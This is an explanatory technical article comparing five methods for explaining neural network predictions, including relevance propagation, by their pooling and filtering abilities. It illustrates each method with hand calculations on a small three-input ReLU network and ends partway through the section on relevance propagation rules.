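# Pooling and filtering in five methods for explaining neural networks: sensitivity analysis, simple Taylor expansion, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation

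## Background: heatmaps, pooling, filtering and the table of 2017

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into one or more numbers, such as a score for "boat", through a long chain of simple calculations whose settings were adjusted during training on many examples. The score alone does not show which parts of the photograph produced it. Feature attribution methods try to show this. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) defines them as methods that explain a single prediction by giving each input feature, such as a pixel, an importance score. Colouring each pixel of the image according to its score produces a heatmap, or map for short. Each map belongs to one input and one chosen output of the network.

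*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes feature attribution as one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods for it. A 2017 tutorial, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller), compares five of the older methods by two abilities, pooling and filtering. Pooling means combining the scores of a group of inputs into one number. Filtering means keeping only the part of a map that passes through a chosen place inside the network. The comparison fits in a table of five rows and two columns, but reading it requires some knowledge of what happens inside a network.

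### Inside a network

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to the sum before applying the function. In image networks the function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), given in *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) as max(0, x). It leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before.

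A network small enough for pencil and paper shows these parts at work. This worked network has three inputs, a hidden layer of three ReLU neurons, one output that only adds, and no biases. For the input x = (1, 3, 1) the hidden neurons come to:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) = ReLU(1 + 3 − 1) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃) = ReLU(−1 + 3 + 2) = 4
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) = ReLU(1 − 6) = 0

The output is f = 3h₁ − h₂ + h₃ = 9 − 4 + 0 = 5.

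This calculation from input to output is called the forward pass. The first hidden neuron raises the output by 9 and the second lowers it by 4. The third, h₃, has a sum of −5, so its ReLU returns zero and it adds nothing to the output, even though its weight in the output is positive. Explanation methods differ in how they treat an inactive neuron like h₃ when they work back from the output to the input.

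The inputs of the worked network form two groups, A (x₁ and x₂) and B (x₃). In an image, A might be two pixels on an object and B a background pixel, and someone might want to know how much of the 5 comes from the object.

The gradient lists, for each input, how fast the output changes when only that input changes slightly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, h₁ rises to 3.1, h₂ drops to 3.9 and h₃ stays at zero, so the output becomes 9.3 − 3.9 = 5.4. The output has risen by four times the change in x₁, so the gradient with respect to x₁ is 4. For large networks, software computes the gradient by backpropagation, a single sweep from the output back to the input that applies the chain rule of calculus at each layer, instead of changing inputs one at a time.

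A convolutional filter in an image network is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position of the image. One filter may respond to edges and another to corners (*Machine learning with neural networks*, 2019). The outputs of one filter at all positions form a feature map, or channel. Max-pooling layers then shrink the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Its first layer has 96 filters, which produce 96 feature maps, and a max-pooling layer then takes the maximum over regions of 3 by 3.

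### The five methods

Montavon and colleagues illustrate heatmaps with a photograph of boats. The network finds evidence for the class "boat", and the explanation method maps that evidence back to the pixels. Pixels on the boats turn red, while most of the background stays blank. The five methods compute such heatmaps in different ways.

Sensitivity analysis gives an input a high score if changing it slightly would change the output a lot. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this idea to large image classifiers. Simple Taylor expansion compares the input with a reference point where the output is zero, and assigns each input feature its part of the difference in output. Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus, runs the network's layers in reverse, from a chosen activation down to the pixels, and sets negative values to zero along the way. Guided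 backpropagation, a variant of deconvolution introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), also blocks values from passing back through neurons that were inactive in the forward pass. Relevance propagation (layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP) divides the output value among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the next layer down, and so on, by rules meant to conserve the total. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced this method.

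These methods are old by the standards of the field, but researchers still use and test them. *Feature salience* (2026), for instance, tested deconvolution and two variants of relevance propagation with watermarked, darkened and brightened images.

### What pooling and filtering are for

A heatmap with one score for each colour value of each pixel holds 150,528 scores for a 224 by 224 image, the size used by Zeiler and Fergus. Questions about a prediction rarely concern just one of these scores. Adding the three colour scores of a pixel is a form of pooling, and so is adding the scores of all the pixels in a region. In the worked network, pooling replaces three scores with two, one for group A and one for group B.

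An example with horse photographs shows why heatmaps are useful. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier, on a standard collection of photographs. The two did almost equally well on the class "horse", with average precision (a summary of how well a classifier ranks the right images first) of 81.60 percent for the network and 80.45 percent for the Fisher vector model. The network's relevance map highlighted the horse, but the Fisher vector model's map put nearly all the relevance on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner of the image. When the researchers removed the tag, the Fisher vector model's map changed completely, while the network's map hardly changed.

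One heatmap was enough to find the tag, but checking thousands of photographs by eye is impractical. To check that many, a user wants one number for the relevance on the horse and another for the relevance everywhere else. Bach and colleagues computed a figure of this kind for all 20 classes in the collection, from the relevance inside and outside the box that marks the object.

Filtering separates evidence by the part of the network it passes through. This is useful because two pieces of evidence can lie in the same picture, or even on the same pixels, and still travel through different parts of the network. Zeiler and Fergus found a feature map in the fifth layer of their network for which the image patches that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common. When they projected its activity back to the pixels, they saw that it responded to grass in the background. Suppose a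 network with such a feature map labels a photograph "sheep". The ordinary heatmap combines evidence from the wool, the outline of the animal and the meadow. A user who suspects that the meadow influenced the label needs a filtered map, which shows only what passed through the grass feature map. In the worked network, filtering to h₁ means keeping what flows back through h₁ and discarding what flows back through h₂ and h₃.

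Both words have older meanings in the same literature, so they are easy to confuse. A max-pooling layer is part of the network and runs in every forward pass, whereas pooling in the tutorial's sense is applied to a finished map and changes nothing in the network. A convolutional filter is a grid of weights, but filtering here means setting the backward signal to zero everywhere in a layer except at the chosen neurons. The backward signal is the quantity that a method carries from the output back towards the input. Zeiler and Fergus also call one step of deconvolution "filtering", but that step applies the convolutional filters in flipped form and is part of every run of the method.

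### The table and its reasons

The table differs between the tutorial's two versions. The preprint of June 2017 has plain ticks and blanks. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) revised the table for *Digital Signal Processing*, which put the article online that October, but they left the filtering column unchanged.

| Method | Pooling, preprint | Pooling, journal | Filtering, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
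| Sensitivity analysis | ✓ | ✓ (pools variations of the output) | – |
| Simple Taylor expansion | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Deconvolution | – | applicable, but without clear meaning | ✓ |
| Guided backpropagation | – | applicable, but without clear meaning | ✓ |
| Relevance propagation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Montavon and colleagues justify the pooling column by decomposition. If a method splits a quantity into a sum of scores, any subtotal of those scores is also a share of that quantity. Pooling computes such subtotals, like merging slices of a pie chart. Relevance propagation splits the network's output. Simple Taylor expansion does too, but only in part for most functions; the split is exact for ReLU networks without biases. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation produce patterns that do not add up to the output, so the preprint leaves their pooling cells blank.

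The tick for sensitivity analysis has a weaker justification, because the method splits up a measure of how steeply the output changes around the input. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity scores show what would make the image more or less of a car, while a user usually wants to know what makes it a car. The preprint explains this in the text but prints the same tick as for the other two. The journal version adds the qualification to the table.

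The journal's change to the entries for deconvolution and guided backpropagation is also an improvement. One can add up the numbers in a deconvolution map, but the total is not a share of anything in particular. A blank cell doesn't show whether an operation is impossible or has a result with no clear interpretation.

Filtering relies on propagation through the network's graph, meaning its neurons and the connections between them. A method that works back layer by layer has a signal at every layer, and a user can keep only the part that belongs to a certain neuron or feature map. This separates components that would be mixed together in the finished heatmap. The journal version gives the example of a network that learns several tasks at once, where some hidden neurons serve one task and others serve them all. Filtering for each set in turn gives separate explanations of what matters for the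 one task and what matters for every task. Sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor expansion get no tick for filtering. The reason is less obvious than it looks, because backpropagation, which supplies their gradients, is also a pass back through the graph.

Only relevance propagation has a tick in both columns, and the three people who wrote the tutorial also co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced the method. In the journal version, they call their overview "somewhat biased towards the authors view". The bias matters more for the choice of columns than for the individual marks. Anyone can check whether a set of scores adds up to the output, but a different method might have come out ahead in a table with other columns, such as how simple a method is to run.

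Sarpong and Commey, who did not work on the 2015 paper, also record which methods yield scores that sum to the output, measured against a reference point. They mark relevance propagation "yes" and both deconvolution and guided backpropagation "no", as expected from the tutorial. They disagree with the tutorial about gradient times input, the form that simple Taylor expansion takes in ReLU networks without biases. They say its scores sum correctly only if the model is linear. According to the tutorial, the scores also sum correctly for piecewise linear functions whose output doubles when the input doubles. The two accounts therefore disagree about the worked network, which has ReLUs and no biases.

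## Maps from the gradient and from altered gradients

Sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor expansion use the true gradient of the output. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation send a signal back through the same connections but alter one step on the way, so the numbers that reach the input no longer form a gradient. For the input (1, 3, 1) of the worked network, the four methods give these maps:

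| Method | How the scores arise | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | gradient, squared | 16 | 4 | 25 |
| Simple Taylor expansion | gradient times input | 4 | 6 | −5 |
| Deconvolution | backward signal, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Guided backpropagation | as deconvolution, but inactive neurons also block the signal | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The maps disagree even about which input matters most. Sensitivity analysis ranks x₃ highest, simple Taylor expansion x₂ and deconvolution x₁.

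### The gradient of the worked network

Backpropagation begins at the output with a signal of 1, the derivative of the output with respect to itself. The output is 3h₁ − h₂ + h₃, so the signals that arrive at the three hidden neurons are 3, −1 and 1. Each signal then passes back through a ReLU. The sums of h₁ and h₂ are positive, so a small change in either sum changes the neuron's value by the same amount, and the signals 3 and −1 stay as they are. The sum of h₃ is −5, so a small change leaves h₃ at zero, and backpropagation replaces the signal of 1 with 0.

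The remaining signals travel back over the connections of the first layer, and each connection multiplies them by its weight:

- x₁ receives 3 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 4
- x₂ receives 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2
- x₃ receives 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −5

The gradient is therefore (4, 2, −5). Its first entry matches the earlier experiment, in which raising x₁ by 0.1 raised the output by 0.4.

### Sensitivity analysis

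Montavon and colleagues define the score of an input as the square of its partial derivative, which is the gradient's entry for that input:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

This gives scores of (16, 4, 25) for the worked network. They add up to 45, the squared length of the gradient, rather than to the network's output of 5.

Researchers had used the method for medical diagnosis, ecological modelling and predicting whether a chemical causes mutations before anyone applied it to images. Simonyan and colleagues brought it to large image classifiers. They took absolute values instead of squares and kept the largest of the three colour values for each pixel. Their reasoning starts from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it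 near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

Squaring the gradient or taking its absolute value discards the sign, so in the worked network x₃ gets the highest score even though raising it lowers the output. x₂ gets the lowest score, even though simple Taylor expansion attributes more of the output of 5 to it than to any other input. As with the car detector, the scores measure how sensitive the output is to each input rather than how much each input contributed to it.

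An input can also matter a lot and still have a gradient of zero. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, discuss the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The ReLU returns zero there, so the output is 1, and small changes to x don't affect it. Sensitivity analysis therefore gives x a score of zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output to 0. This problem is usually called saturation.

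Another weakness is that the map can change abruptly when the input hardly changes. Montavon and colleagues demonstrate this with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. Its output is continuous, but the scores jump wherever the two numbers are equal. The worked network has similar boundaries. At (1, 0.51, 1) the sum of h₃ is just below zero, and the scores are (16, 4, 25). At (1, 0.49, 1) the sum is just above zero, so h₃ becomes active, the gradient changes to (5, 0, −5) and the scores change to (25, 0, 25). The output changes only from 0.02 to 0, but the score of x₂ drops from 4 to 0. A large network has a boundary of this kind for every ReLU, which helps explain why gradient maps of photographs look noisy.

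Even so, Simonyan and colleagues found the maps good enough to locate objects. They used them in the localisation part of a 2013 image recognition challenge, with a network trained only on image labels, not object positions. They took the object's typical colours from pixels in the top 5 percent of scores and the background's from pixels in the bottom 30 percent. A segmentation algorithm then used these colours to find the whole object, because the gradient map might pick out only its most distinctive part. The method had an error rate of 46.4 percent with five guesses per image. The winning system, which was trained for localisation, had 29.9 percent. The group's own entry from the year before, also trained on object positions, had 50.0 percent on the same data.

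Gradient maps remain standard teaching material. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents them before any newer method and warns that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

### Simple Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion rebuilds a function from its value and its derivatives at one chosen point. Around a point x̃ it reads:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + higher-order terms

The derivatives in the sum are those at x̃. The higher-order terms contain second derivatives and beyond, which describe how the function curves. Simonyan and colleagues also refer to a Taylor expansion, but they expand around the image itself and use only the derivatives, as Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out. Simple Taylor expansion chooses a root point instead, a point x̃ where the output is zero. The term f(x̃) then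 disappears, and the sum has one term for each input. These terms are the scores:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

In ReLU networks without biases these scores account for the whole output, for two reasons.

One reason is that such a network has no curvature except where a neuron crosses zero and switches between active and inactive. Inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive neurons form a linear region, in which the network is a weighted sum of its inputs. In the region around (1, 3, 1), the worked network is f = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 5x₃, so all its second derivatives are zero.

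The other reason is that the network scales with its input. If someone halves all the inputs, every sum in the network halves too. No sum changes sign, so the input stays in its linear region, and the output also halves. Shrinking the input towards zero therefore leads to a root point without ever leaving the region. Montavon and colleagues use the point εx, where ε is a positive number that approaches zero. With ε = 0.01, the reference point is (0.01, 0.03, 0.01), its output is 0.05, and the scores are (3.96, 5.94, −4.95), which add up to 4.95. As ε shrinks further, x̃ drops out of the formula:

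Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is gradient times input. For the example network, the scores are (1 × 4, 3 × 2, 1 × (−5)) = (4, 6, −5), which add up to 5.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the gradient-times-input scores sum to the output in every ReLU network without biases. The proof uses only the scaling property, f(kx) = k·f(x) for any positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives the sum of the scores on the left and f(x) on the right. The model need not be linear for this to hold, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong about the worked network.

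According to Montavon and colleagues, an input is relevant in this method if it is present in the data and the network reacts to it. Because of the first condition, an input of zero always gets a score of zero. If zero stands for black, the method gives a black cat's fur a score of zero even when the network recognises the cat by its fur. What zero stands for depends on how the images were prepared. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, subtract the average training image from each photograph, so a zero in their network is a pixel of average brightness.

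### What the root point and the biases do

The worked network has many root points, and they lead to very different maps:

| Root point | Scores of (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| close to (0, 0, 0), along the line to x | (4, 6, −5) | 5 |
| (1, 3, 2) | (0, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (−0.25, 3, 1) | (5, 0, 0) | 5 |
| (3, 1, 3) | (−10, 0, 10) | 0 |

The first three root points lie in the same linear region as the input, so the scores for each sum to 5. But x₃ gets −5 in one row and +5 in the next, because its actual value of 1 lowers the output by 5 compared with a value of 0 and raises it by 5 compared with a value of 2. Readers therefore need to know the root point to interpret a Taylor map.

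The point (3, 1, 3) lies in a different region, where h₃ is active and the gradient is (5, 0, −5). A Taylor expansion at this point does not account for the change in gradient between it and (1, 3, 1), and its scores sum to zero.

*Integrated Gradients*, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with such bends by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference point to the input. Multiplying this average by the difference between the two points always gives scores that sum to the difference in output. The choice of reference point still matters, and the paper suggests a black image for image networks. The method takes considerable computation, about 20 to 300 gradient calculations per map according to *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021). That paper also proves that a network without biases needs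 only one calculation if the reference point is zero, because the gradient is then the same all along the line and Integrated Gradients reduces to gradient times input.

Biases break the scaling property. Suppose h₁ in the worked network has a bias of 1. It now comes to 4, and the output rises to 12 − 4 = 8. The gradient is still (4, 2, −5), so gradient times input still sums to 5 and leaves 3 unexplained. Srinivas and Fleuret give the exact size of the gap, with one extra term for each bias b in the network:

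f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ b · ∂f/∂b

Here the derivative with respect to the bias is 3 and the bias is 1, so their product supplies the missing 3. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) states that first-order terms are enough to explain a ReLU network because the higher-order terms become zero. This is true inside a linear region, with or without biases. With the bias, expanding at the root point (1, 3, 2.6) still divides the output of 8 exactly among the inputs. But a network with biases may have no root point in the region of the input, and computing gradient times input does not produce one.

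The gap can be large in real networks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that a network using only its bias term still classified more than 30 percent of test images correctly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages recorded during training, add hidden biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the ordinary biases. One remedy is to build the network without biases. Hesse and colleagues did this in two application areas and found that accuracy fell surprisingly little.

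Many newer networks also have parts that are not piecewise linear. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, view a network as a set of weights that depend on the input. For ReLU and max-pooling layers, the gradient equals those weights. For smoother activation functions such as GELU, and for the attention layers of language models, the gradient differs from the weights because it also includes how they change with the input.

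*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) measured the consequences in the language models Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", multiplying the ordinary gradients by the input did not reproduce the models' output. Golden then froze the nonlinear factors, such as the attention weights, at their values for this prompt and recalculated the gradients. The product then matched the output with a relative error of about one in a million. The frozen version describes the model only at that prompt, and its gradients no longer predict how a small change to the prompt would affect the output.

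### Deconvolution

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see which patterns in an image excite a feature map deep inside a network. After the forward pass, their method sends a chosen activation back towards the pixels, repeating three steps at each layer:

1. *Unpooling.* A max-pooling layer discards most of its input, so nobody can fully reverse it. During the forward pass, the method records where each maximum was. These records are the switches. If the largest of four values was in the top right corner, the backward signal goes to the top right corner, and the other three positions get zero.
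2. *Rectifying.* A ReLU sets all negative values of the backward signal to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reason that feature maps never contain negative values after a ReLU in the forward pass, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't either.
3. *Transposed convolution.* The signal travels back over the connections of the convolutional filter, with the same weights. In practice this means applying each filter flipped vertically and horizontally. The flip comes from the change of direction: a pixel at the left edge of one filter position is at the right edge of another, and it collects signals from both.

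The worked network has no max-pooling layer, so only the last two steps apply. A signal of 1 at the output arrives at the hidden neurons as 3, −1 and 1, just as in backpropagation. Rectifying changes this to 3, 0 and 1. The first layer's weights then give:

- x₁: 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4
- x₂: 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1
- x₃: 3 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −3

Zeiler and Fergus start from the activation instead of 1. In the worked network, starting from the activation of 5 multiplies every score by five, giving (20, 5, −15). The pattern stays the same, and starting from 1 makes the scores easier to compare with the gradient. Input scores can be negative, like the −3 for x₃, because no rectification follows the last set of weights.

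The neuron h₃ did not fire for this input, but deconvolution lets its signal through because the signal is positive. This adds 1 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 2 from the score of x₂. The neuron h₂ fired and lowered the output by 4, but it has no influence on the map because its signal is negative.

This calculation did not use the input values 1, 3 and 1. With a starting signal of 1, deconvolution returns (4, 1, −3) for every input to the worked network. Samek and colleagues describe the same limitation in image networks. Apart from the starting value, the switches are the only information from the particular image that enters the backward pass. So without max-pooling layers, the method shows features typical of the network and cannot explain an individual image.

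Zeiler and Fergus's network did have max-pooling layers, and they used the maps to study it. For each feature map they looked at the nine strongest activations across many images. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dog faces and the legs of birds, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The maps also showed how features developed during training. Features in the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while those in the upper layers needed 40 to 50.

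Zeiler and Fergus also used the maps to improve the leading image classifier of the time. They found that its first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail and that its second layer contained artefacts from sampling the image too coarsely. They reduced the first filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them in steps of two pixels instead of four. The changes removed the artefacts and improved classification.

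Zeiler and Fergus tested whether deconvolution maps show what excites a feature map by sliding a grey square across several photographs. The feature map's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure visible in the deconvolution map. This supports the view that the maps show what a feature map responds to, but they may not explain the classification. In the same test, on a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

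### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg and colleagues built a network with no max-pooling layers and therefore no switches. Deconvolution still produced clear patterns for the first three layers, but it gave no sharp, recognisable structure in higher layers. They explain the difference by what the layers learn. A neuron in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which the weights alone can reveal. A neuron in a high layer responds to many different versions of an object, so a useful picture has to depend on the input image.

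Guided backpropagation restores the information that deconvolution ignores. After setting negative signals to zero, it also blocks the signals at inactive neurons, as the ordinary gradient does. In the worked network, the signals 3, −1 and 1 first become 3, 0 and 1. The inactive h₃ then blocks its signal, which leaves 3, 0 and 0. Only the signal at h₁ remains, and h₁'s weights give the map (3, 3, −3). The map now depends on the image through the pattern of active neurons instead of through the switches.

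To compare the methods directly, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling layers to the already trained network, which gave them switches to use or leave out. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, but deconvolution, they wrote, "fails completely" without them. They acknowledge that this comparison was somewhat unfair to deconvolution because the network had not been trained with those layers, so they repeated it on a network that had max-pooling from the beginning. Guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures. They judged these results by eye, though, and a clean picture can still misrepresent what the network computed.

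Guided backpropagation is still used outside image recognition. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to show which parts of a signal led a network to its diagnosis.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues compared deconvolution with the gradient layer by layer in 2013. Both methods use flipped filters in a convolutional layer, and deconvolution's switches send a signal to the same place as the gradient of a max-pooling layer. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. Guided backpropagation, from a year later, also differs from them only at that layer.

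Let z be a neuron's sum in the forward pass and R the backward signal that arrives at it. The three rules, with their results for the hidden neurons of the worked network, are:

| Method | Signal passes if | h₁ (z = 3, R = 3) | h₂ (z = 4, R = −1) | h₃ (z = −5, R = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

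*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the methods by the source of the information that determines what is blocked. For the plain gradient, this information comes from the layers below, and so ultimately from the image. For deconvolution it comes from the layers above, and for guided backpropagation it comes from both.

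The test R > 0 discards evidence against the output, such as the −1 at h₂. The deconvolution map sums to 2 and the guided map to 3, while the output is 5. Discarding a negative signal can also lower the scores of inputs that support the output. The −1 at h₂ would have raised the score of x₁, because x₁ lowers h₂ and h₂ lowers the output, but both altered methods discard it.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) write all three rules as a single formula and note that the rules coincide in a linear model, which has no ReLUs. Any difference between the maps therefore comes from the ReLU rule. Nie et al. attribute the crisp look of the altered maps to the combination of the backward ReLU and small convolutional filters, and conclude that these maps largely reconstruct the image.

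Satkiewicz and colleagues have since replaced the other test, z > 0, with a gradual switch. A neuron with z just below zero still passes part of its signal, and one with z far below zero passes almost none. The rule keeps negative signals, which deconvolution discards, and doesn't change the forward pass. Across three image networks and several ways of making maps, replacing the gradient with their backward signal improved the result in 46 of 60 comparisons.

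## Maps from relevance propagation

Relevance propagation can use different rules to divide the output among the neurons of each layer. Researchers call the resulting scores relevance. Three common rules give these maps for the input (1, 3, 1):

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 4 | 6 | −5 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 10 | 9 | −14 | 5 |

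All three maps add up to the output, yet they disagree about whether x₃ counts against it.

### How a neuron passes relevance on

Suppose a neuron k has relevance R_k. It sends a share of this, written R_{j←k}, to each neuron j in the layer below. The shares must meet two conditions:

Σⱼ R_{j←k} = R_k

R_j = Σ_k R_{j←k}

The upper line is the local conservation rule, which makes each neuron pass on exactly the relevance it has. The lower line defines a neuron's relevance as the sum of the shares that reach it. Adding up all the shares between two layers gives the total relevance of each layer, so the two totals are equal. Repeating this argument from the output down to the input gives Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare the process to an electrical circuit, where the current that flows into each junction must also flow out.

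Many divisions meet these conditions. Bach and colleagues therefore present the method as a set of constraints rather than one algorithm, and they warn that conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. One of their examples divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the worked network, this would turn the hidden neurons' contributions of 9, −4 and 0 into relevance of 3.46, 1.54 and 0, so h₂ would get positive relevance even though it lowers the output. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives a cruder example, a map that conserves the total but explains nothing because it always puts the whole output on the first pixel.

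### The basic rule and the gradient

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed in the forward pass. If aⱼ is the value of neuron j and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to k, its contribution is aⱼwⱼₖ. With z_k for the whole sum at neuron k, the share is:

R_{j←k} = (aⱼwⱼₖ / z_k) · R_k

At the output of the worked network, the sum and the relevance are both 5, so the hidden neurons get their contributions of 9, −4 and 0 as relevance. They pass it on as follows:

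| From | Relevance | To x₁ | To x₂ | To x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 9 | 3 | 9 | −3 |
| h₂ | −4 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 6 | −5 |

The share of 1 from h₂ to x₁ is the indirect support that deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard.

The map is the same as the one from gradient times input, and this holds for every ReLU network without biases. To see why, divide each active neuron's relevance by its value and call the result c. An active ReLU neuron has a value equal to its sum, so a_k and z_k cancel and the basic rule becomes:

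Rⱼ = aⱼ · Σ_k wⱼₖc_k

The sum runs over active neurons only, since inactive neurons have zero relevance. Dividing by aⱼ gives cⱼ = Σ_k wⱼₖc_k, the step backpropagation uses to compute the gradient. Both calculations also start from 1 at the output, where the relevance equals the value. So c is the gradient at every layer, and the relevance of an input is its value times its gradient. In the worked network, c is 9/3 = 3 for h₁ and −4/4 = −1 for h₂, the same signals as in the gradient calculation.

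The two maps differ for smoother activation functions. *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?*, from the documentation of the relevance propagation library LXT, covers SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Relevance passes through the activation function unchanged, so relevance propagation multiplies c by the ratio SiLU(z)/z, whereas backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of SiLU. At z = 1 the ratio is about 0.73 and the slope about 0.93. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not.

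In ReLU networks, the basic rule has the same weaknesses as gradient times input. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues point out that the rule's implicit reference point, an input shrunk almost to zero, is usually far from the actual input, which can cause spurious negative scores. The other rules deliberately depart from the gradient.

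### The epsilon rule

The basic rule divides by z_k, which can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −4.99 and has relevance 1. It would send out shares of 500 and −499. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_k:

R_{j←k} = aⱼwⱼₖ / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

With ε = 1, the shares shrink to 4.95 and −4.94. They sum to 0.01, so the stabiliser has absorbed 99 percent of the neuron's relevance.

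Such an explosion cannot happen in a ReLU network that uses only the basic rule. The ratio of a neuron's relevance to its value is the gradient, so a neuron with a tiny value also has tiny relevance. An explosion can happen when another rule has put relevance on a neuron whose value is close to zero. This problem later affected several versions of the method for language models.

A larger ε also weakens the relevance that passes through weakly active neurons, which can make a map less noisy. In the worked network, ε = 0.01 in both layers gives the map (3.98, 5.97, −4.98), which sums to 4.97. With ε = 1, the map is (2.54, 3.63, −3.21), which sums to 2.96, or 2.04 less than the output of 5. Montavon and colleagues report that researchers have used the epsilon rule successfully to classify texts by topic.

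### The alpha-beta rule

The alpha-beta rule avoids cancellation by handling positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of the 2017 tutorial, where a plus marks positive parts and a minus negative parts, it reads:

R_{j←k} = (α · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σⱼ(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ − β · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σⱼ(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻) · R_k

Here α − β = 1 and β is at least zero. In the 2015 paper, the rule has a plus sign before β and the constraint is α + β = 1, so β has the opposite sign there.

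With α = 1 and β = 0, each neuron passes all its relevance to the inputs that increased its value. In the worked network, only h₁ contributes positively to the output, so it gets the full 5. Of the inputs to h₁, x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 3, so they get 1.25 and 3.75. Like deconvolution, this version ignores negative evidence, but it still distributes the full output. The 1 to 3 split here depends only on the first layer, and critics have questioned whether such maps reflect later layers enough. Excitation backprop uses the same rule but has a different motivation.

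With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron sends twice its relevance to the inputs that raised it and subtracts an amount equal to its relevance from those that lowered it. At the output, h₁ gets 10 and h₂ gets −5. The next step gives:

| From | Relevance | To x₁ | To x₂ | To x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 10 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| h₂ | −5 | 5 | −6 | −4 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 9 | −14 |

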